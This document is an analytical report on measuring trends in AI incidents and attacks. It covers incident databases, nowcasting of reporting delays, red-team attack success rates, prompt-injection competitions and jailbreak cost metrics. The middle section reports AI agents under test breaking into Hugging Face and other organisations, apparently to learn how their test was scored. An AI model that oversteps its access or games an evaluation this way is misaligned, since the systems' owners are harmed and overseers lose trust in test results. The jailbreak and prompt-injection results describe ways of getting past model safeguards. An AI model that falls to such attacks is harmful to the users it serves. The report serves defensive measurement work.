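The best-known annual incident counts based on the AI Incident Database appear in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* gives 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from the year before, which implies 149 for 2023. The *AI Index Report 2026* gives 362 for 2025, up another 55%.

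The series counts reported AI incidents and controversies, not attacks. The 2026 edition describes three incidents as examples: antisemitic posts by Grok, romance scams with deepfake videos of a Chinese actor, and fake websites that imitated a bankrupt fabric retailer. None of the three was an attack on an AI system. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the series up to 2024, and one of its examples is the use of AI in US prisons to monitor inmates' calls.

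If attacks on AI systems made up the same 2% to 3% of incidents in 2025 as in Atherton's batch, about 7 to 12 of that year's 362 incidents would be such attacks. A number that small could easily double from one year to the next by chance.

Even as counts of harms, the three figures are hard to compare because editors keep adding incidents to past years. The 2024 edition of the AI Index gave 123 incidents for 2023, and the 2025 edition gave 149, 21% more. The 2025 and 2026 editions both give 233 for 2024, so the later edition appears to repeat the number first published.

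| Comparison | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth to 2024 | Growth to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series as usually cited | 149 | 233 | 362 | 56% | 55% |
| First published figure for each year | 123 | 233 | 362 | 89% | 55% |

The usual series shows steady growth, while the figures first published for each year show growth slowing. The first-published figures give a fairer comparison because reports for each year had about the same time to accumulate. The 2025 figure is already out of date, since editors added at least 37 more incidents with 2025 dates between May and July 2026, about 10% of the published total.

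The 2026 edition also cites the OECD monitor, which reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, and notes that both databases show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both rely largely on the news. The OECD points out that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. A survey of organisations, which doesn't depend on news coverage, has mixed results. According to Stanford HAI, the share that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

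News coverage can increase while the danger decreases. The self-driving car company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Abraham and colleagues found that Cruise's collisions in California's mandatory reports then dropped to almost zero, while self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database increased because of the media attention. A widely reported attack on an AI company could have the same effect if it led other companies to take vulnerable systems offline.

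### How counting rules change a trend

Mengesha and colleagues searched both databases for cases involving chatbots and self-harm. In the OECD monitor, they found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, which describe a general pattern instead of a particular event, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. These cases are not attacks, but the same problems would arise with attacks.

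| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor, all matches | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD monitor, individual cases | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| AI Incident Database, all matches | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |

The last row leaves out three safety tests and three composite stories from 2025. Both databases show a threefold increase in individual cases, but there are too few cases to estimate the true rate reliably.

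Duplicates distorted the trend because the number of entries per case rose. The OECD monitor had 8 entries per individual case in 2024 and about 26 in 2025. It groups articles within a rolling window of four days, so a story produces more entries the longer the media follow it. For example, an article about a lawsuit months after a death can create a new entry.

A count of attacks would need the same cleaning, because a single attack can appear in a security company's disclosure, in news coverage, and in other companies' annual reports. An analyst should give each attack one identifier and attach every later report to it. The analyst should keep general warnings, such as an article about the dangers of prompt injection, in a separate file.

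Mengesha and colleagues point out that attacks are harder to count than most other harms because attackers don't declare what they do and failed attacks go unreported. The team also looked for data breaches at large financial companies in which the attackers had used AI. The AI Incident Database had one match for the first year and two for the second, while the OECD monitor had three and then four. Verizon's annual breach reports recorded 927 confirmed breaches in the financial sector in the first period and 1,300 in the second, but didn't record which involved AI. The team concluded that it could not determine the trend.

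### Correcting for reporting delay

Of the incidents numbered 1471 to 1592 in Atherton's batch, 119 have a date. About two thirds of these (78) took place before the three-month batch began in May 2026, including 47 before 2026. Charting incidents by date of entry would therefore show many old events as new, and using the date of the event instead would undercount recent ones.

Nowcasting corrects the second kind of chart. It uses past delays to estimate how many recent events have happened but have not yet appeared in the record:

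estimated incidents = recorded incidents ÷ share normally reported by that age

To estimate that share for self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution to past delays, which means that the logarithms of the delays roughly follow a bell curve. Their parameters, 2.84 and 2.59, give:

share reported within t days = Φ((ln t − 2.84) ÷ 2.59)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, available in any spreadsheet. The formula implies that half of all incidents are reported within about 17 days. The average delay is much longer because some reports take years.

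Suppose an analyst counts incidents on 30 June and treats each incident as if it had happened in the middle of its month. The recorded numbers in this example are invented.

| Month | Recorded by 30 June | Age in days | Share normally reported | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | 10 | 75 | 72% | 14 |
| May | 9 | 45 | 65% | 14 |
| June | 7 | 15 | 48% | 15 |

Recorded incidents fall by 30% from April to June, but the estimates are almost level. The estimates are also very uncertain. June has seven recorded incidents, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 25, even if the delay curve is exactly right.

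The delay curve for self-driving cars may not suit attacks. Abraham and colleagues found a median delay of one day for deepfakes since 2021, because a deepfake usually becomes public as soon as somebody posts it. An attacker who steals a credential, however, tries to go unnoticed. Attacks need their own delay curve, but estimating one requires many attacks with known dates.

An incident enters a database after two delays, first from the event to a published report and then from that report to the database entry. Abraham and colleagues measured the first delay, and the AI Incident Database has a page that shows the time to the first report. Neither includes the second delay, which can be much longer. In the batch that began in May 2026, Atherton added a manipulated video from Kosovo dated August 2025. An analyst who counts entries has to model both delays, or the correction for late entries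 will be too small.

Nowcasting also assumes that reporting works as it did in the past. If a new law speeds up disclosure, more of the recent events will already be in the record, and a curve based on past delays will overestimate how many are still to be reported. Nowcasting also cannot account for attacks that are never reported.

### Attacks by AI agents in 2026

Several cases from 2026 show how much delays can vary. In each, AI agents entered or tried to enter other organisations' systems, mostly during tests.

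In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In the autumn, agents run by the testing company Trajectory Labs tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI, according to the AI Incident Database.

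| Case | Event | Public disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July | 3 to 5 days |
| Anthropic's tests | From April | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Epoch AI | Late October | 15 November | 2 to 4 weeks |

A first disclosure can also leave out what an analyst needs to classify the case. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI only found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, the case would have looked like an ordinary break-in.

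An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department's website in June. The OECD monitor has an entry about the breach dated 10 November, when the prime minister announced a new AI regulator in response. A chart based on that date would put the breach five months too late. If the monitor also has an entry from when the breach first became known, it counts the breach twice.

These were attacks by AI systems, so they don't automatically belong in a count of attacks on AI systems. The Hugging Face breach is particularly hard to classify. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

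Whether the Hugging Face breach counts as an attack on an AI system depends on how broadly an analyst defines the target. Many AI systems download their models from Hugging Face, which makes it part of their supply chain. An analyst who includes the supply chain would count the breach, while one who counts only running models and agents would not. The case for including it would be stronger if the agents had changed a model that other people then downloaded.

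The Hugging Face breach also doesn't fit the usual idea of an attack that uses AI as a tool, because nobody appears to have told the agents to break in. It fits easily in a database of AI incidents, since an AI system caused harm, but not in a database of criminal groups. The number of attackers is unclear too, because the breach can count as one event, 700 agents or one company's test.

The practical solution is to record the target, the attacker and any human instructions in separate fields, so that analysts can include or exclude such cases without reclassifying the whole database. Under a narrow definition, they would put the Hugging Face breach in a separate series of attacks by AI agents.

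### What one case study proves

A case study can explain an attack in far more detail than a database entry. For example, the ShadowRay attack, described in ATLAS, involved Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across many machines. Ray's interface for submitting jobs did not require a login, so anyone who could reach it could run code on the machines.

Researchers reported this as a vulnerability in 2023 (CVE-2023-48022). Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputed that it was a flaw because it had designed Ray for closed networks and expected operators to control access. Because of the dispute, some security scanners did not warn about the problem, and many operators didn't know they were exposed.

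In *ShadowRay* (2024), the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been using the interface since at least September 2023, about seven months before its report. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters (groups of connected machines). The attackers installed cryptocurrency miners and could reach passwords and access keys stored on the machines. In *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025), Oligo described a later campaign in which attackers exploited the same interface and used compromised clusters to find and infect others.

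The case shows that an attacker could get from an open port to a company's computing power and credentials without tricking a model. It also shows which controls failed. The interface had no login, operators left it open to the internet, and a disputed CVE did not get them to close it. Anyone who runs Ray can check for the same conditions, even though such attacks may be rare.

The case can't show how often attackers break into Ray clusters. Oligo found the compromised machines because it searched for them, and a company that searched elsewhere might have found more or none. To calculate a rate, an analyst would need to know how many clusters were reachable, for how long, and how many of them Oligo could examine.

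Oligo's two reports are too few to establish a trend. The second campaign may have been larger than the first, or Oligo may have known better what to look for. Its estimate of exposed Ray servers rose from a few thousand at the time of the first report to more than 230,000 in the second. The later figure is higher than the total Censys found for 44 AI products in October 2025, so the two companies must have counted different things. Readers can't treat the increase as growth in exposure unless they know how Oligo arrived at both numbers.

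The attack's date also depends on the counting rule. The first campaign falls in 2023 if dated by first known use, or in 2024 if dated by publication. ATLAS lists it as a single case study, even though it affected hundreds of clusters.

Other ATLAS case studies describe exercises in which researchers attacked a system to test it. In one, Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, tested an internal Azure service. The study of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016, describes a real incident. ATLAS labels each study as an exercise or an incident, so the two are easy to separate. Even then, the number of incidents mainly reflects which cases illustrate a technique well, and a tenth attack that used the same technique as the first nine would have little chance of getting its own study.

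### What reporting laws will add

Mandatory reports could fill some of these gaps, as California's collision reports did for self-driving cars, but the laws passed so far will probably add little public data on attacks.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | No duty to publish |
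| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | Anonymised annual summary |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Safety incidents | No duty to publish individual reports |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Exploited flaws and severe security incidents | Some flaws, once a fix exists |

Under the EU AI Act, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports or share them with the public. Much of the data will also come late, because the duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

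The two state laws apply to only a handful of developers, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Under California's law, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The attack on Cline's users would fall outside both laws because Cline doesn't develop frontier models.

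The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to attacks, although it isn't specific to AI. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report a flaw in their products within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA can add a flaw to the public European vulnerability database once a fix exists and the manufacturer agrees.

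This could reveal exploited flaws in AI software that the KEV catalogues miss. The law mainly covers products that companies sell in the EU, so it will reveal little about hobby projects or services that run entirely on a provider's servers. It is also unclear how manufacturers will treat disputed flaws. A company that considers a missing login part of the design, as Anyscale did, might decide it has nothing to report.

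More laws may require incident reporting. According to the OECD monitor, the regulator that Australia announced in November 2026 will require rapid reporting of AI incidents. Each new reporting requirement will probably raise the number of recorded attacks, even if attackers do nothing new. Analysts should mark the date each requirement takes effect on their charts and, for at least a year, continue a separate series that uses only the old sources.

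## Using red-team results as a measure over time

Incident counts depend on somebody noticing and reporting an attack. Red-team tests avoid this problem because the testers carry out the attacks themselves and know how many they tried. A test measures susceptibility, which is whether an attacker with a given goal, level of access and amount of effort can succeed against a system. It doesn't measure how often real attackers try, so a model can do badly in tests during a year when nobody attacks it.

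A model's attack success rate can change greatly with the test conditions. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 commercial models, first with single messages and then with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.7% of the single messages and 24.7% of the multi-turn attacks succeeded. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate fell from 64.9% with single messages to 30.9% with multi-turn attacks. Turning on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut its multi-turn rate from 88.3% to 43.5%. A success rate published with only a model's name is therefore hard to compare with other results.

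### Three versions of the attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve a stated goal under stated conditions. Test reports use at least three versions of it:

per attempt = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

per scenario = scenarios with at least one success ÷ all scenarios

after k attempts = chance of at least one success in k attempts

A scenario combines one task with one harmful goal. For example, an agent sorts a user's email, where an attacker has planted a message to make the agent hide an urgent deadline.

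If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the third version follows from the first:

success after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, if nobody stops the attacker before the last attempt.

Real attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. From the single-attempt rate, the formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured rates are lower probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If half of all scenarios were unbreakable and the other half had p = 2%,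 the average would still be 1%, but the success rate after 100 attempts would be 43% instead of the 63% that the formula gives for p = 1%. Testers should therefore measure the rate at several values of k instead of calculating it from the single-attempt rate.

Success rates that are counted differently can make one result look far worse than another. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study of two methods for jailbreaking a model, which means getting it to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. The study reported a success rate of 31% for one method, based on one response per request, and 89% for the other, based on whether the best of 392 responses was harmful. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

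### What zero successes allow

The true success rate of an attack can be above zero even if no attempt succeeds in testing. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on that rate is the p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of independent trials. This is roughly 3 ÷ n, so with zero successes in 300 trials, the true rate could still be up to about 1%.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an automatic safety check replaces most requests for the user's permission. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm tested it for Anthropic by running 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and found an attack success rate of 0.00%. If all 720 runs were independent, the upper bound on the true rate would be 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario tend to end the same way, so the effective number of trials could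 be as low as 72, which would raise the upper bound to about 4%.

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, then designed an attack for this product and succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of tries. His result doesn't contradict either bound, because both apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Running the same 72 scenarios a thousand times each would have narrowed the interval without revealing Rehberger's attack.

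### Prompt injection results in system cards

In a system card, a developer describes a model and the tests run on it before release. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 is one of the more useful for measuring change because it also reports results for an older model, Opus 4.8. In the results below, both models used extended thinking (reasoning before they answer) and had no additional safeguards.

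| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03% of attempts, 23 of 40 scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.14% of attempts, 7 of 14 scenarios | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browser use, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5% of attempts, 81 of 129 scenarios | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios |
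| Gray Swan benchmark, 1,130 fixed attacks | 0.5% after 1 attempt, 5.5% after 15 | 0.2% after 1 attempt, 2.0% after 15 |

Opus 5 did better on every row, but the size of the improvement depends on how success is measured. In coding, the share of successful attempts fell by 92%, while the share of scenarios with at least one success fell by only 43%, from 58% to 33%. The second measure matters more when an attacker can keep trying. It is also less certain because there are only 40 scenarios. The 95% interval for the 25-percentage-point drop runs from about 4 to 46 points.

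The coding test may also favour the newer model. Gray Swan's automated attack tool, Shade, was refined against "a previous set of models", and Anthropic then used the resulting attacker on the latest ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that earlier set, the attacks were tailored to it but not to Opus 5.

Joining results from different cards is riskier. VentureBeat reports that in the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, 17.8% of single attempts in computer use succeeded, and attacks succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Since 78.6% is 11 of 14, the test probably had 14 scenarios, as in July. Together with the July results, this suggests a steady decline in the number of scenarios where attacks succeeded, from 11 to 7 to 1.

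In coding, however, the attack success rate was 0% against Opus 4.6 in February and 7.03% against Opus 4.8 in July. Either the newer model was much more vulnerable or the test had become harder. A harder test seems more likely, since Shade's developers keep improving it, but the published rates can't show which explanation is right. Retesting Opus 4.6 in July would have shown whether the test had become harder.

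Anthropic has also replaced Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, because its models had scored at or near the best possible score for several releases, which left no room to show improvement. The new benchmark, in the last row of the table, uses 28 new scenarios. A chart of Anthropic's results therefore needs a break where the benchmark changed, and ideally at least one model would be tested on both.

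Results for OpenAI's models show that an apparent trend can depend on the choice of test. On the new benchmark, Anthropic measured almost no change in the attack success rate after 15 attempts, which was 20.8% for GPT-5.5 and 20.0% for its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI reports six times fewer failures for GPT-5.6 Sol than for its best model of four months earlier. But OpenAI's figure is for direct prompt injection, while Anthropic's is for indirect prompt injection. Anthropic was also testing a competitor's models through their public service, which may have included extra safeguards.

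### Public competitions

Gray Swan also runs competitions in which members of the public attack AI agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one of the first. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives what are probably that competition's totals, 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and more than 62,000 successes, a success rate of about 3.4%.

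A later competition, held with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, was limited to indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models and succeeded in 8,648 (3.2%). This rate is close to the earlier competition's, but that doesn't mean agents stayed equally vulnerable, because the organisers had changed the models, scenarios and scoring.

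In most scenarios of the later competition, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the second condition, so its published rate is 8.5%. Adding such a condition between two rounds could halve the success rate even if the models stayed the same.

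The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt, per submission or per scenario. Participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. Dividing the successes by the 67,634 submissions instead of by all attempts gives 12.8%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate per attempt, 0.5%, but participants attacked it successfully in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

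Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and on two others, including Gemini 3 Pro. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. Because the attacks were identical, this is a much better comparison than one between two competitions. It still favours the newer model, because some of the attacks were included for having already succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none for having succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro. Leaving out the attacks originally found against Gemini 2.5 Pro would make the comparison fairer.

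Zorz (2026) warns in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a large number of successful attacks may include many copies of a few ideas. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but 63 of the remaining successes were near-copies of one template, which worked in 21 scenarios and came from a single participant. Their 95% interval for agents that use tools, 4.68% to 4.96%, is probably too narrow because it doesn't account for similarity between attempts.

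The competition now takes place regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, April, June, July and August. The organisers planned new scenarios and the latest models for each round. This keeps the test current, but the rates from successive rounds form a trend only if the rounds share some models.

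Gray Swan's public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* comes closer to a fixed test for many companies' models. It covers 54 models on a private benchmark of jailbreaks that seek help with chemical weapons. Among the newest models, from November 2026, a single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures measure safeguards against misuse by a model's own user, so they don't continue the series on prompt injection.

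### Expert time and cost

Success rates become less informative as they approach zero. An alternative is to measure how long a skilled attacker needs to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second. (A universal jailbreak works across a range of harmful requests.)

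That is a fortyfold difference, but it comes from one search per model, and luck plays a large part in such searches. If an expert is equally likely to find a jailbreak in any given minute, the times for two equally strong models would differ at least 40-fold in about 5% of comparisons. The first model was jailbroken through a publicly known weakness, while the second required a new jailbreak, which makes a real difference between them more likely. The comparison still doesn't show how models in general changed over those six months, because the institute also found large differences between models released at about the same time.

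The time needed to jailbreak a model also depends on the type of request. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026 the institute needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against cyberattacks. The earlier seven-hour result came from a test of a different kind of misuse, so the drop to six hours doesn't show that progress had stopped.

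Cost can serve the same purpose as time. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models in July 2026. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those two models is only known to be above $14,200. A chart should show such results as lower limits.

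The same tests show how much the success rate depends on the attacker's skill. With Grok 4.5 unchanged, 63 of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks (6%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of 500 attacks that experts had helped to design (77%).

FAR.AI built its attacks from publicly documented techniques and found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards. But the UK AI Security Institute found them in every round of testing before release, according to the security company Penligent. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks the institute reported, which may partly explain FAR.AI's result, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

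### Why a falling rate can mislead

Once developers know a test, they can prepare for it. Dziemian and colleagues gave the participating companies the attacks that had worked on their own models, so they could improve their defences. OpenAI goes further by training its models on attacks from GPT-Red, an automated attacker it built for this purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. This is real progress against GPT-Red, but weaker evidence of progress against attackers who work differently.

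Real attackers can also adapt to the current system, while a fixed test contains attacks written for earlier ones. Researchers have repeatedly found that fixed test sets understate what adaptive attackers achieve, including against defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that fixed sets can give a false sense of security. In OpenAI's replica of the Gray Swan competition, for example, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human participants had succeeded in only a small share.

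Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, but a more skilled attacker with the same access could exceed them. The rates are high because participants could see the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack.

Errors in scoring can distort a trend even when the scoring rules stay the same. Many tests use another model as a judge, and Chouldechova and colleagues give the effect of its mistakes:

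measured rate = share of successes recognised × true rate + false alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 1% of failed attacks as successes. If the true success rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls from 5.5% to 1.4%. A tenfold improvement looks less than fourfold because most of the later "successes" are false alarms. The measurement can also overstate the improvement if the judge misses more successes with the new model, for example because that model's replies are worded differently.

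Finally, operators may give a safer model more to do, so successful attacks can increase even when red-team results correctly show that the model has improved. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 planted instructions in a year and follows 2% of them, which makes 20 successful attacks. Its successor follows only 0.5%, so the operator connects it to more mailboxes and websites, where it reads 10,000 in a year and follows 50. If the operator has also given it access to payments, each successful attack may do more damage than before.

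### A protocol for repeated tests

A repeatable measurement needs one test that stays the same and another that keeps up with attackers. The following steps combine them:

1. Write down the exact system under test, including the model version, settings, tools, permissions and safeguards. Do the same for the attacker's access and goal and for what counts as success.
2. Build a frozen set of scenarios and attacks for comparisons over time. Keep it private, and leave out attacks that testers selected because they had beaten one of the systems in the comparison.
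3. Run a fresh adaptive test each time to estimate the current level. The attackers should be free to develop new methods against the system in front of them.
4. Give the attackers the same budget for every system, in attempts, hours and money. If they use it up without success, report the result as "more than" that amount.
5. Retest the old system beside the new one, with the same attackers and the same scoring. Vary the order, so that the attackers don't always practise on the old system first.
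6. Have people check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each system, and correct the rates if the errors differ.
7. Publish the number of attempts and successes for each scenario, the rates at several values of k, and 95% intervals.

The fifth step separates better defences from better attackers. In this invented example, both systems face the adaptive test:

| | First year's attackers | Second year's attackers |
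|---|---|---|
| Old system | 5% | 12% |
| New system | Not yet released | 4% |

Comparing only the results published at each release would show a small improvement, with the attack success rate falling from 5% to 4%. But the same attackers succeed a third as often against the new system as against the old one, 4% of the time instead of 12%. The rate against the old system rose from 5% to 12%, so the attackers improved, provided that their budget stayed the same.

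Providers eventually withdraw old models, so the old system may not be available for long. Testers can keep a second reference, such as an open-weight model, whose files anyone can store and run. They should test it in every round with the same settings. Its results on the frozen set should barely change, so a large shift would point to a fault in the test or the scoring.

The frozen set will eventually stop being useful, either because nearly every attack fails or because developers have learned what is in it. Before retiring it, testers should run it and its replacement on the same systems in at least one round. They can then show two overlapping series instead of joining unrelated numbers into one line.

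The scenario is usually the right unit for calculating confidence intervals, since attempts within a scenario tend to succeed or fail together. One method is to draw scenarios at random from the test, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original. The analyst calculates the success rate across all attempts in the drawn scenarios, then repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of these rates is the interval. If a few people or one automated tool produced most of the attacks, the interval will still be too narrow, because it doesn't account for the different attacks another team might have found.

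Detecting a small difference between two low attack success rates requires a large test. Testers need about 2,300 independent trials per system to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 2% from one of 1%. A test with 14 scenarios can detect a collapse in the success rate but not a gradual decline. For example, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in one of 14 computer-use scenarios, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 34%.

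## Testing whether exposure grows faster than recorded attacks

To compare exposure with attacks, an analyst needs one question that both counts help to answer. Mengesha and colleagues write such questions in a fixed form: among [subjects] that [have this opportunity for harm], how many [events] per [period]? They adapted it from evidence-based medicine, where a similar template specifies the patient, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. For exposed AI servers, the question could be:

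Among AI servers that strangers can reach from the internet, how many does an outsider take over per quarter?

The meaning of a takeover rate depends on which servers are counted. The number of takeovers per reachable server depends on how often attackers try and how often they succeed, while the number per attacked server depends only on how often they succeed, which makes it a better measure of defences. For this reason, Lin and colleagues treat exposure as part of what an evaluation measures, not as a correction to add afterwards.

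A question can also be too narrow. If a search for takeovers of Langflow servers in hospitals finds no complete matches but dozens of partial ones, such as takeovers in other industries, the analyst should probably widen the question.

### Matching units and dates

Both counts should cover the same products and follow the same rules at both dates. If the earlier figure for exposed Ollama hosts were a snapshot and the later one a cumulative count, for example, the number of exposed hosts would appear to rise sixfold.

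The periods also need to line up, with enough time for late reports to arrive. Mengesha and colleagues wrote a script that searches incident databases for matching events and compares the two most recent complete periods, leaving a three-month gap before the search date. If attacks were reported as quickly as self-driving car incidents, about 74% of those from the last day of a period would be public by the search date. The actual share is probably lower. The script gives no result if either period has fewer than three full matches.

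### Estimating the two trends

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure in each period, using the best evidence available. Mengesha and colleagues sort this evidence into four tiers.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | Crash reports that companies must file |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | Miles driven, pieced together from industry announcements |
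| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Attempted break-ins at banks |
| 4 | Abstain | Experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. For self-driving cars in the United States, reported crashes with injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025 (tier 1), while miles driven rose from about 57 million to about 187 million (tier 2). Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.5. Confidence in this result is medium because the mileage estimate is the weaker of the two.

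Tier 2 allows indirect measures. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure to deepfake software from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked the main programs, giving less weight to older bookmarks. A similar estimate could cover AI agents on laptops, which internet scans miss, although a bookmark doesn't show that anyone runs the program.

### Four trajectories

The two trends that determine the classification are exposure and harm per unit of exposure.

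| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

Self-driving cars are "mitigating", although the number of crashes nearly doubled. The label describes the risk per mile and says nothing about the total.

Small errors in the estimates can move a case from one cell to another, so Mengesha and colleagues simulate the uncertainty:

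1. Give each of the four quantities (harm and exposure in both periods) a best estimate and an uncertainty factor, u. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate.
2. Draw a random value for each quantity: estimate × e^(σZ), where σ = ln u ÷ 1.96 and Z comes from a standard normal distribution. For harm, discard any value below the number of events already on record.
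3. Calculate the exposure trend, ln(E₂ ÷ E₁), and the trend in harm per exposure, ln(H₂ ÷ H₁) − ln(E₂ ÷ E₁).
4. Assign the draw to a trajectory, or to "unclassifiable" if either trend is within 0.05 of zero, which is a change of about 5%.
5. Repeat this thousands of times and calculate the share of draws in each category.

A final adjustment lowers the shares of the four trajectories when the draws disagree about direction. In the study's main example, conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations about self-harm rose from about 4 million to 12 million. With factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The shares of the four trajectories can add up to no more than the difference, 68%. The final shares are 58.6% mitigating,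 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

The method has no formal way to set the uncertainty factors, so the analyst chooses them by judgement. The simulation also draws all four errors independently, so it treats a scanner's constant overcount as uncertainty even though it cancels out of the trend. The simulation accounts for a change in the scanner's method only if the analyst chooses a large enough factor.

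### Why deliberate attacks resist the method

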